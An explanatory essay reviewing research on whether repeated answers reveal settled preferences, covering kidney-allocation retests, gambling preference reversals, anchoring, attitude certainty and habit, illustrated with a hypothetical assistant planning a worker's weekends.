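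### Choosing who gets a kidney

A lot can happen in the two years between waves of an election panel. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over just two weeks. They wanted to know whether one survey is enough for building AI systems that reflect people's moral views, since researchers who build such systems usually run only one.

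Each question described two fictional patients, and the participant chose which should get the only available kidney. In Study One, which recruited 30 people, the patients could differ in the decades of life they would gain, their number of dependent children, how much they drank before diagnosis, and their past serious crimes. Study Two recruited 82 people and varied the patients' years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant, and weight.

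Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each session. Most pairs were random, but six were repeated every day, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. To make these harder to recognise, the researchers varied the order of the features and which patient was on the left. They designed three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, would work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, would work 40 hours and was obese.

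Some participants stopped early, and the results come from the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers requested.

For each repeated pair, Boerstler and colleagues gave each participant a stability score, the percentage of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten scores 80%, as does someone who picks B eight times. The lowest possible score is 50%.

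Someone who answers ten times by flipping a coin will usually score above 50%, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly. The more common side comes up 6.23 times on average, for an expected score of about 62%, and about one coin-flipper in nine would score 80% or more. The expected score falls to about 59% with twenty answers, the most that anyone in Study Two could give to a repeated pair, and rises to 75% with only two. A stability score therefore means little unless we know how many answers it is based on.

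Participants answered much more consistently than coin-flippers would have. In Study Two, average stability was over 99% for two of the easy pairs, 99% for the third, and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the controversial ones. In Study One, only one of the supposedly controversial pairs really divided people, and its average stability was 89.7%. Boerstler and colleagues summarise the instability on controversial cases as around 10% to 18%, although average instability for these four pairs ranged from about 10% to 14%. Individual stability scores on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two never changed an answer on a repeated pair.

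The pair described above shows why it helps to ask again. Participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, which is about what random choice would produce, so a single survey could not have shown whether they held differing views or were choosing at random. But the average stability score was 86.4%, far above the roughly 59% expected from random choice, so most people did have a view about these two patients, and the views differed.

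### Close calls and slow answers

Why did people change their answers at all? Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature, and then gave each patient a score by adding up the weighted features. The method, called a Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the gap between the two scores determines the odds of choosing one patient over the other:

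log(probability of A / probability of B) = score of A − score of B.

If the two patients' scores differ by 2, the participant picks the higher-scoring patient about 88% of the time. If they differ by 0.4, that falls to about 60%. So a person whose priorities never change can still give different answers to the same question when the patients are nearly tied.

In Study Two, people's answers on the controversial pairs were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The number of features on which the patients differed mattered much less. One easy pair differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and still had 99% stability.

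Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. Slower answers were no more stable than answers overall. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they went against their own usual choice. For the pair above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. In Study Two, but not Study One, people who took longer over a controversial pair also showed a weak tendency to be less stable on it.

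The likely explanation is that close calls are both slower and less stable, though the study was not designed to establish causes. We can't treat stability as a sign of careful thought, because the steadiest answers in these studies were to questions that people found easy. A person might find a question easy because they settled it long ago after a lot of reflection, or because they never thought it needed any.

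Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people's priorities changed across sessions. They trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and checked how often two models of the same person would make the same choice. In Study Two, using their more flexible type of model, the average was 79.6%, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. By this measure, participants agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The researchers also simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, and models of those people agreed 88.6% of the time.

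They take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people changed how they decided. That may be true, but real people would waver on close calls even if their priorities were fixed, and the simulated people never did. Some of the gap could come from that difference alone.

The samples were small and mostly American, and nobody in them had a personal stake in the answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features. They report on 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, again more often when they found the choice difficult.

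With more participants, Keswani and colleagues could look at how individuals changed. The largest group, 153 people, had unstable answers and changed how heavily they weighted each feature from session to session. Another 147 had stable answers and fairly stable priorities, and over time they relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them.

This narrowing has at least two possible explanations. The participants may have worked out what they cared about by making choices, in which case their later answers are better evidence of their values. Or they may have got tired and stopped reading the rest of the description, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from a record of choices alone, even over several sessions, and also need to know people's reasons.

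### From having a view to endorsing it

A good retest can show that a person has a view. If someone answers the same question many times, in varied order, and is far more consistent than chance, something about them keeps producing that answer. An assistant's record is weaker evidence because the user decides when to bring the subject up. Boerstler and colleagues recorded an answer every time they showed a pair, whereas an assistant hears only about the weekends when the worker wants a plan. If the worker asks for one on ten Fridays out of twenty and takes the other ten weekends off, the assistant's record shows ten requests out of ten, while the worker's real stability score is 50%.

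Even a complete record would not show whether someone endorses an attitude, as was the case with Frankfurt's addicts. A woman who always gives the kidney to whichever patient drank less scores 100% for consistency. She may believe that drinking should count, or she may have had an alcoholic father and wish she could judge drinkers more kindly.

In Study Two, a window after every choice showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to, and they had to confirm or go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials on any repeated pair. Yet on the controversial pairs, about 12% to 14% of their answers went against their own usual choice, and they had confirmed those answers too. Clicking "yes" involves very little reflection, but these results show that people can approve of a choice and later approve of the opposite one.

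Wavering doesn't rule out endorsement either. Someone might fully approve of weighing waiting time against years of life and still go back and forth when two patients come out nearly level. A researcher could find out what participants endorse by showing them the priorities their choices imply and asking whether they stand by them. Keswani and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which is to point out inconsistencies to people with unstable answers. Asking the woman who always turns down the drinker whether she stands by that priority would reveal more about her endorsement than an eleventh session of choices.

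## Preference reversals and answers that depend on how the question is put

The kidney researchers always asked people to choose between two patients. Different patients might have come out ahead if the researchers had asked people to score each one out of 100. In research on gambling, people often choose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other.

### A likely $4 and an unlikely $16

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets like this one:

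- A safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- A long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The safe bet's expected value is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot's is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. In standard economic theory the same underlying values determine both answers, so someone who prefers the safe bet should also ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare,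 and 83% of the students never made it.

The students weren't indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average rating was 3.10 for choices of the safe bet that they later contradicted and 3.06 for those they didn't contradict.

Careless mistakes can't explain the results either. Suppose a student has one true preference, which is for the safe bet with probability p, and answers wrongly at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. We can then calculate p(1 − p) from the frequencies of the four possible combinations of answers. In this experiment it was 0.295, which is too high, because p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. The closest the model can get is p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. But students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher 42.5% of the time, and chose the long shot and priced the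 safe bet higher 3.1% of the time.

All of these bets were imaginary. In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after each received long instructions on why it paid to name an honest price. Eleven of them still made the expected reversal at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973) reports that the casino's patrons made the same reversals, including on bets that would lose money on average.

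The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), partly by giving people a financial reason to answer carefully. The reversals persisted, and by the usual measure were more common with incentives than without. Later theoretical work has questioned that measure, so it's safer to conclude only that money didn't eliminate the reversals.

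### Steady answers that contradict each other

In the roulette experiment, the students made each choice three times and priced each bet three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student. His safe bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and his long shot had an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. He chose the safe bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

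His choices alone would show that he always preferred the safe bet, while his prices alone would show that he always preferred the long shot. Test-retest agreement, which the election panels measured over years, can't reveal this conflict when every retest uses the same method. But his answers come from a single experiment, and the experimenter reminded students of their first two answers before asking for the third. The reminders probably made the students' answers look steadier.

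The interviewer, Sarah Lichtenstein, showed him how the contradiction could lose him points. He agreed that he would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he liked better, and sell that for 401. He would then hold neither bet and be 149 points poorer, and she could repeat the trades indefinitely. He saw the problem at once and tried to fix it, but it felt wrong to him either to price the long shot below 400 or to say that he would be happier playing the long shot.

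An assistant could create a similar record without noticing. Suppose it opens every Friday session by asking the weekend worker, "Which reports do you want to finish this weekend?" and the worker names two reports every time. If it had instead asked, "How much would someone have to pay you to give up this Sunday?", the worker might have named a large sum every time, and the record would suggest that the worker treasures free Sundays. Either record could be stable for months, partly because of how the assistant worded its question.

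### Why the method changes the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain this by saying that people use different shortcuts for pricing bets and choosing between them. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts downwards, usually not far enough. Some people multiply the prize by the chance of winning it and forget about the loss. For the pair above, that gives $3.96 for the safe bet and $5.28 for the long shot. People choosing between the two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare them feature by feature.

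A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this. The more the long shot's possible loss exceeded the safe bet's, the more often people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but this difference had no comparable effect on the prices they gave. The relative size of the prizes affected prices (0.55) but not choices (−0.03).

In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) explain the pattern by "scale compatibility", the idea that a feature gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so prizes count for more in pricing than in choosing. The same idea explains a reversal they found with delayed payments, which involve no gambling. Eye-tracking research also fits this explanation, since people look more at probabilities when they choose and more at amounts when they bid.

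This makes the effect of a question partly predictable. A question that requires an answer in hours will probably draw attention to whatever the user already measures in hours, such as the backlog, and away from things that are harder to count, such as how the children feel about Sundays. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments did not involve planning a weekend.

### Prices that start from a Social Security number

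One arbitrary question can also affect a series of later answers. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, and then the most they would pay for it. These answers could lead to a real purchase, under rules that made it in the students' interest to answer honestly.

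Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. For every product, the top group's average was 2.2 to 3.5 times the bottom group's. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people often have only a range of acceptable prices in mind. A shopper might think anything from $5 to $30 is reasonable for an ordinary bottle of wine. If she happens to agree to $25, she will then price a better bottle above $25. Her later answers are consistent with each other because they all follow from the first, which could easily have been different.

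Another experiment used an unpleasant noise, so that people had no market price to remember. The participants, mostly students, listened to a high-pitched sound for 30 seconds and said whether they would hypothetically hear it again for a set payment, which was 10 cents in one group and 50 cents in another. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of three lengths, three times each. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for about 40. Both groups sensibly wanted more for longer sounds, but the gap between them did not noticeably narrow over the nine rounds.

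The first number even outweighed later ones. In an experiment with three different noises, one group considered offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, and another considered them in reverse. By the third noise, the first group had just seen 90 cents and the second 10, but the first group still asked for less, 45 cents compared with 63.

For the weekend worker, the first number might be six hours of work in a plan for Saturday. The worker could then ask for eight hours when the backlog is long and four when it is short. Those requests would look like a considered policy even if the six was a guess.

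### Mixed replications

Other researchers have reproduced these results with varying success. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, that anchoring had very weak effects on how people valued ordinary goods and none on how they valued lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and reported that they failed to replicate it. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones.

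Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran three more experiments on what people would pay for products and combined their data with earlier studies. They found the anchoring effect generally robust, with no sign that publication bias had produced it. It was stronger when the high and low starting numbers were further apart relative to what people would typically pay. Differences in procedure didn't explain why earlier results had varied so much.

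*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2019) reports a larger experiment in Amsterdam that found no clear anchoring effect. In it, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price, so that a 6 and a 4 meant €6.40. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that amount, then named their lowest selling price. Participants whose rolls were in the highest fifth asked for only 7% more than those in the lowest fifth, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

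The effect probably exists in some settings, but the threefold differences among 55 business students are a poor guide to its usual size. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that their null result may have come from using a familiar product and an obviously meaningless number. Unlike a die roll, an assistant's suggestion may reasonably seem informative to users, so it might influence them more, though that influence would also be less arbitrary.

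### Do people construct their preferences or discover them?

Many psychologists take these findings to show that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind. Ariely and colleagues go further in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, arguing that, at least in some situations, people don't reliably know whether even a familiar activity is pleasant. If so, there may have been no settled view about weekends for the assistant's first question to uncover.

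Plott proposed an alternative in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view people do have coherent underlying preferences, but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them reliably. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and easily swayed, and later answers come closer to what they really want.

Answers could become steadier with practice under either view, so steadiness isn't evidence for one over the other. A better test is whether people who start from different numbers eventually give the same answers. If they are discovering what a noise is worth to them, an arbitrary first offer should gradually stop affecting their answers.

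Some evidence favours Plott. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied reversals with incentives, repetition and feedback, both inside and outside markets. According to Collins and James (2015), reversals became less common in these experiments. In some experiments, the reversals that remain after repetition and feedback are equally common in both directions, as we would expect from random mistakes.

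But Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in the 1996 experiments adjusted their bids in response to the market price, which reflected other people's bids. They may have been learning what others would bid rather than what they themselves preferred. When Ariely and colleagues auctioned their unpleasant noise to small groups, bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that started with a high number stayed far above those that started with a low one. The Amsterdam participants' valuations also became more alike within each group after they traded with one another.

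The noise experiments therefore support the view that people construct their preferences, at least for amounts of money. The evidence for underlying preferences is stronger for rankings. People agreed that the keyboard was worth more than the trackball whatever their Social Security number, and in one experiment the starting number had no detectable effect on how annoying people ranked the noise compared with missing a bus or finding their milk spoiled. Someone may know they prefer a free Sunday to a Sunday of reports without a fixed idea of how many hours of work would be too many.

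Even if the worker constructed the preference in the first session, they could still endorse it now, at least if Frankfurt is right that endorsement doesn't need a good history. But nine later answers that follow from the first add little evidence about what the worker wanted before that session.

### Asking in a second way

An answer that stays the same across sessions may still depend on how the question is put, which we can test by asking in a different way. One answer to a new question can be stronger evidence than ten to the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we want to know whether the weekend worker's preference is independent of the assistant's usual question or a product of it. If ten matching answers to that question have a probability of 0.8 either way, they don't help us decide. Now someone asks the worker to choose between two complete weekends, one with the reports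 and one without. If the probability of choosing the reports is 0.8 when the preference is independent of the wording and 0.2 when it isn't, that choice has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of independence from 0.5 to 0.8.

The new question has to be one that could plausibly produce a different answer. In the first gambling experiment, when students chose the long shot, they also priced it higher than the safe bet 94% of the time. That agreement isn't strong evidence of a stable preference, because pricing pushes nearly everyone towards the long shot. When they chose the safe bet, they priced it higher only 17% of the time, and those cases are better evidence of a preference that doesn't depend on whether people are asked to choose or to set a price.

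The two questions also have to be about the same thing. A worker who wants to finish the reports this weekend and have free weekends next year hasn't contradicted themselves. Agreement between the answers still isn't endorsement, since Frankfurt's unwilling addict would choose the drug and pay a high price for it while wishing he didn't want it.

Contradictory answers can at least give people something to reflect on. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students in the roulette experiment and pressed them to resolve their contradictions. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how they could lose points indefinitely, and two refused. Some of the nine who changed may have given in to the pressure rather than discovered what they wanted. Another student's comments suggest that a person can also approve of an inconsistency. He recognised that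 he was using "two different models" to choose and to price, but said "I wouldn't change them" and thought both were good enough for betting.

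## A rigged quiz and certainty without extra thought

When Lichtenstein pressed students to resolve their contradictory answers about bets, two refused to change anything. They may have thought it over and been satisfied, or they may not have wanted to think about it. Lasting preferences are ambiguous in the same way. The weekend worker may keep asking for help because they once considered keeping weekends free and decided against it, or because they stopped listening to anyone who mentions the idea.

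### Careful thought and lasting attitudes

Much of the evidence that thought makes attitudes last comes from research on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Elaboration means examining the merits of information in light of what one already knows. People do more of it when they care about the subject and have the time and attention. Someone who elaborates forms an attitude based on how good the arguments seem, while someone who is distracted or uninterested may rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's credentials. Both may end up with the same attitude, but the model predicts that the attitude of the person who thought more will last longer and resist attack better.

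Haugtvedt and Petty tested this in 1992 by comparing students who enjoy thinking with students who don't. In one experiment, an advertisement for an answering machine persuaded both groups, but two days later the students who enjoy thinking had kept more of their new attitude. In another, both groups read a warning about a food additive and then a message defending it, and the students who enjoy thinking kept more of the view they had formed from the warning.

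Lindenberger (2025) explains in *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* that elaboration can build up organised knowledge, which helps people produce counterarguments when challenged. They may keep an attitude even after forgetting the original arguments, because it came from their own reactions to those arguments. So a worker who chose in April to work weekends, and can't remember why in June, may still have thought it through.

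We can't simply infer thought from durability, because other things make attitudes last too. According to Petty and colleagues, attitudes based mainly on emotion tend to change less over time than those based mainly on beliefs. Some people's attitudes are also steadier in general. *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time* presents an 11-item questionnaire about how stable people think their attitudes are, and their scores predicted how stable their attitudes actually were on several topics. A worker with a high score might have made the same request for two months even if they had thought little about it.

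### The quiz

In 2008, the psychologists Jamie Barden and Richard Petty separated how much people had thought from how much they believed they had thought. In one experiment, described by Petty and colleagues, college students read strong arguments for a new internet policy at their university. Some then took an easy quiz about the message, and others took a very hard one. The experimenters told the students that their scores reflected how much they had thought about the message.

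The students who took the easy quiz came to believe they had thought more about the message, felt more certain of their attitudes and were more willing to act on them. But they were no more favourable to the policy than the other students, and the difference in perceived thought didn't come from a difference in actual thought. Barden and Petty explained this with a "thoughtfulness heuristic", a rule of thumb that if you have thought a lot, you must be right.

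Outside such experiments, people do have some idea of how much they have thought. Lindenberger reports that the correlations between actual and perceived thought in Barden and Petty's work ranged from 0.30 to 0.57. Squaring these gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, only about 9% to 32%. If the weekend worker says they have thought about their schedule a lot, that is only weak evidence that they have.

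Barden and Petty measured people's intentions. Moreno, Requero and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to actual behaviour in four studies, reported in *Attitudes and attitude certainty guiding pro-social behaviour*. In the first, 281 Spanish undergraduates rated their bond with their country and then decided how much of €30 to give to another Spaniard. The bond predicted generosity better among students who believed they had answered the questions about it carefully. Careful people may differ in other ways, so two later studies manipulated how much thought people believed they had given. In one of these, students' attitudes towards comprehensive exams predicted whether they signed up for a real mentoring programme, and predicted it better when the researchers had persuaded them that they had thought a lot. A difference in certainty helped to explain the result.

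None of these findings shows that believing you have thought hard makes an attitude last. The link is plausible, because attitudes held with more certainty tend to last longer. In a 1996 study by John Bassili, for example, people who were more certain of their attitude to a political candidate were more likely to have a similar attitude ten or more days later.

Lindenberger tested the other part of durability, resistance to attack, in two experiments with 180 and 174 Canadian students. The students read a case for legal cannabis and took a ten-question quiz. Some then heard that they had answered two more questions correctly than the average student, which supposedly showed deep thought. Others heard that they had answered two fewer. All of them later read a case against legal cannabis. The false feedback changed how much they believed they had thought, but it had no detectable effect on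 their initial certainty or intentions and didn't help them resist the second message. In the second experiment, the students who believed they had thought more were, if anything, slightly easier to persuade, though chance could explain the difference.

These results weaken the case that a flattering quiz score is enough to entrench an attitude, but they don't rule it out. The feedback moved perceived thought by only about half a point on a scale from 0 to 4. If that raised certainty by 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with 174 people split into two equal groups would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it. Cannabis was also a familiar subject, so students probably had reasons for certainty beyond one message and one quiz. The original experiment used a new policy that few students would have had views about.

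An assistant could give similar feedback without meaning to. If it tells the weekend worker, "You've clearly thought hard about this," the worker may become more confident in the plan without thinking about it any further. No experiment described here tested this, but the remark gives people the same kind of information as the rigged quiz score.

### Knowing what you think and thinking it's right

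In 2007, John Petrocelli, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker divided certainty into clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that the attitude is right. The weekend worker could be clear that they want to work on Saturday and still doubt that it's a good idea.

Petrocelli and colleagues found that expressing an attitude repeatedly increased clarity, while hearing that most other students agreed increased correctness. Each made people more resistant to an opposing message. Ten sessions with an assistant could supply both, since the worker states the preference repeatedly and may hear agreement each time. The sessions would then produce some of the worker's certainty, so that certainty would be poor evidence of careful thought before the sessions began.

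Agreement can be a good reason for confidence. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, explains agreement's effect with the psychologist Leon Festinger's old argument that if other people have reached the same conclusion, the information behind it is more likely to be accurate. This makes sense when they judged for themselves. An assistant that would have agreed with the opposite plan provides no such support, although its agreement might feel just as reassuring.

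### Being certain about both sides

Certainty doesn't always make attitudes more stable. Luttrell and colleagues studied how certainty relates to ambivalence among registered voters in Florida. The voters told telephone interviewers in early 1999 and again that June whether they were pro-choice or pro-life. Three quarters of the 418 people who answered both times gave the same answer. In the first interview, they also rated on five-point scales how much they agreed that their views on abortion were "absolutely correct" and that they sometimes had mixed feelings and beliefs about it.

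The researchers estimated how these ratings were related to the odds of giving a different answer in June. In their model, one extra point of certainty changed the logarithm of those odds by

−0.13 + 0.15 × (ambivalence − 2.93),

where 2.93 was the average ambivalence rating. For someone whose ambivalence was one standard deviation below average, an extra point of certainty cut the odds of changing by about 31%. The benefit disappeared at an ambivalence rating of about 3.8. For someone one standard deviation above average, an extra point raised the odds by about 13%, though this increase was small enough to be due to chance.

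In three earlier studies by the same researchers, on students' attitudes to organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney, greater certainty did reliably go with greater attitude change among highly ambivalent students. The Florida study supports the claim that certainty stabilises one-sided attitudes more than mixed ones, but only weakly supports the claim that it makes mixed attitudes less stable.

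Luttrell and colleagues suggest that certainty leads people to trust whatever reactions come to mind. Someone with a one-sided attitude has similar reactions each time, so trusting them produces the same answer. Someone with the conflicting considerations that Zaller and Feldman described will trust whichever ones come up that day, so the answer can change. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty (2008)* similarly proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, instead of always making the attitude stronger.

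A person can become confident in a mixed attitude by weighing both sides for a long time and concluding that each has merit. So someone who wavers may have thought more than someone who doesn't. In that case, an assistant that treated consistent requests as a sign of reflection would wrongly conclude that the person who wavers had thought less.

The survey also asked people whether they felt "torn" about abortion, which is different from having mixed views. People who felt more torn were more likely to change their answer, but this relation didn't depend on their certainty. People can feel torn because they wish they had a different attitude, which resembles Frankfurt's higher-order conflict. But they can also feel torn because they face a decision soon or because someone they respect disagrees, so the feeling isn't a clean measure of whether they endorse their attitude.

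### Closed minds

A person can also keep an attitude by refusing to look at anything that might change it. Petty and colleagues note that highly certain people tend to think less about new arguments, presumably because they believe there is little left to learn. If a false quiz score can make someone certain, it might therefore also make them less inclined to think about the issue, because they believe they already have.

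Some people also want a definite answer, whatever it is, more than others do. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls this the need for closure and says it leads people to "seize" on an early answer and then "freeze" on it. In 1993, he and his colleagues had students discuss a legal case, sometimes with background noise that made further thinking unpleasant and so increased their need for closure. The noise made students harder to persuade if they already had enough information to form an opinion, and easier to persuade if they didn't. A user with a high need for closure might therefore accept the first weekend plan an assistant offers and then defend it for two months. Their quick acceptance would be a warning sign, but someone who looked only at their later consistency would miss it.

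Feeling like an expert may have a similar effect. In 2015, Victor Ottati and colleagues found that people who felt knowledgeable about a subject described themselves as less open-minded about it, which they called the earned dogmatism effect. They argued that society allows experts to be more dogmatic. In some of their experiments they, too, used easy and hard quizzes to make people feel more or less expert. When Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of this work in 2018, the effect appeared with some ways of making people feel expert but not others. Earned dogmatism could therefore explain a fixed preference, but success doesn't necessarily make people less open-minded.

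Moral conviction is harder to classify. Petty and colleagues report that attitudes based on people's morals tend to resist change more than those based on practical considerations. The weekend worker might see finishing a promised report as a moral duty. They could have reached that view by thinking about what they owe their colleagues, or absorbed it from a parent who never took a day off. Either way, they might refuse to discuss it, so we can infer little from their resistance about how the conviction arose.

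People can think hard about a question without being open to changing their minds. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* suggests that certain people may approach opposing information more aggressively because they expect to overcome it, and so find more fault with it. A worker with a clever reply to every argument for a free Sunday has obviously thought about the subject, but perhaps only to defend their original answer.

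### When looking for reasons changes the attitude

Experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that analysing the reasons for an attitude can disrupt it, so a change of mind doesn't necessarily suggest that someone hadn't reflected before. In a 1984 study, the researchers asked some members of dating couples to analyse why their relationship was going the way it was, then asked everyone how well it was going. The answers of those who had done the analysis were less accurate predictors of whether the couple would still be together months later.

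In another experiment, published in 1993, students chose a poster to take home. Those who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking the posters were more likely than the other students to choose a humorous one over a reproduction of a painting. They were also less satisfied with their choice when the researchers phoned about three weeks later.

Wilson argues that people don't fully know the causes of their feelings, so they come up with reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words. They then adjust their attitude to fit those reasons, at least for a while. It may be easier to say why a poster is funny than why a painting is pleasant to live with. The weekend worker could likewise list the reports they need to finish more easily than describe what is good about an empty Sunday.

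The disruption doesn't happen with every attitude, and Wilson and colleagues found in 1989 that it was greater among people who knew little about the subject. Someone who has spent years balancing work and family may be able to examine their reasons without changing their view much, while someone in their first job may reach a different answer each time they do.

Thinking can also reduce certainty without changing the attitude. Haddock and Rothman, in *Forming Judgement of Attitude Certainty, Intensity, and Importance*, asked people to write either three or seven arguments for or against their own opinion on doctor-assisted suicide. Among people with moderate opinions, those who wrote three supporting arguments were more certain than those who wrote seven. Three arguments come easily, but struggling to find a seventh may make a case seem weak. The pattern reversed with opposing arguments,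 where people who tried to find seven were more certain than those who wrote three. Their certainty therefore depended partly on how hard it felt to find arguments.

These findings mean that a worker who hesitates after a serious conversation about weekends may be hesitating because of the conversation. An assistant should be slow to treat the new answer as the true one, and might do better to ask again a few weeks later. The findings don't show that reflection is useless for finding out what people endorse, because explaining why you like a poster is different from asking whether you approve of being influenced by that liking.

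### Which signs help

People can feel certain without having thought much, so an assistant needs evidence that is harder to produce by accident. It could ask the worker for the best case against working weekends. In a 2004 study by Rucker and Petty, people who changed their minds after an advertisement were more certain of their new attitude if they had tried to find faults in its claims. Their certainty had a better basis than a quiz score, because they could have found a reason not to be persuaded.

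But people's own reports of this search are unreliable too. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* describes an experiment in which researchers told people that they had resisted a message either by arguing against it or by thinking of support for their own view. This feedback changed whether the message's supposed strength affected their certainty. An assistant should therefore look at the counterarguments a user can give and put little weight on a claim to have considered them. Even a good list is limited evidence, since a closed-minded person may have collected objections to dismiss them.

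How someone responds to new information is probably a better sign, especially if the response depends on how good the information is. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, compared people who could recall a lot about a subject with people who could recall little. The quality of a message's arguments had more effect on the knowledgeable people, while its length had more effect on the others, as if they assumed a longer message was a stronger one. This suggests looking for whether a person changes their mind when given a good reason but not when given a bad one.

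Suppose the weekend worker says they work Saturdays because of an audit, which is then postponed by three months. If they have a considered policy, they should at least revisit the plan. If they ask for the same Saturday schedule without mentioning the change, habit or a closed mind becomes more likely. To use invented numbers, suppose 70% of people with a considered policy would revisit the plan, and 20% of the others would. Seeing the worker revisit it would then raise the probability of a considered policy from 0.5 to about 0.78. None of the studies above tested this method on long-held preferences whose origins were already known, so the real figures could be much less favourable.

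A failure to respond is harder to interpret, because the new information may not be the kind the attitude is based on. Petty and colleagues describe research in which emotional messages changed emotion-based attitudes more effectively than belief-based ones. A worker who loves the quiet of an empty office might ignore figures about productivity but respond at once to a friend's description of a morning by the sea. Someone who saw only the worker's reaction to the figures would wrongly think the worker was closed-minded.

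It also helps to know whether the person has tried the alternative. In a 1987 experiment by Wu and Shaffer, people who had tasted two peanut butters were more confident in their preference than people who had only examined the packaging. Their extra confidence was sensible, because taste is a large part of what makes a peanut butter good. A worker who has taken several free weekends in the past year and gone back to the reports has similar grounds for preferring them, but one who hasn't had a Sunday off since starting the job has little experience of the alternative.

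## Stale popcorn, compulsive checking and other repetition by habit

A worker who has tried free weekends and gone back to the reports has good grounds for preferring the reports. But people can also keep repeating a choice after they stop liking the result. One cause is habit, which psychologists define as a tendency to respond automatically to a familiar cue, such as a place, a time of day or something the person has just done. Habits form when people repeat the same response to the same cue many times. If the weekend worker has asked for a Saturday plan every Friday at six, sitting down at the desk on a Friday may now be enough to bring the request to mind.

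### Popcorn in a cinema and in a meeting room

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) asked 22 people why they ate popcorn at the cinema, and 17 said that it tasted good or gave a similar reason. They then tested whether taste controlled how much people ate. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn and showed them 15 minutes of trailers, telling them that the study was about personality and interest in films. Some people got popcorn made an hour earlier, and others got week-old popcorn. Afterwards, people rated the popcorn and, as a measure of habit, said how often they ate it at the cinema.

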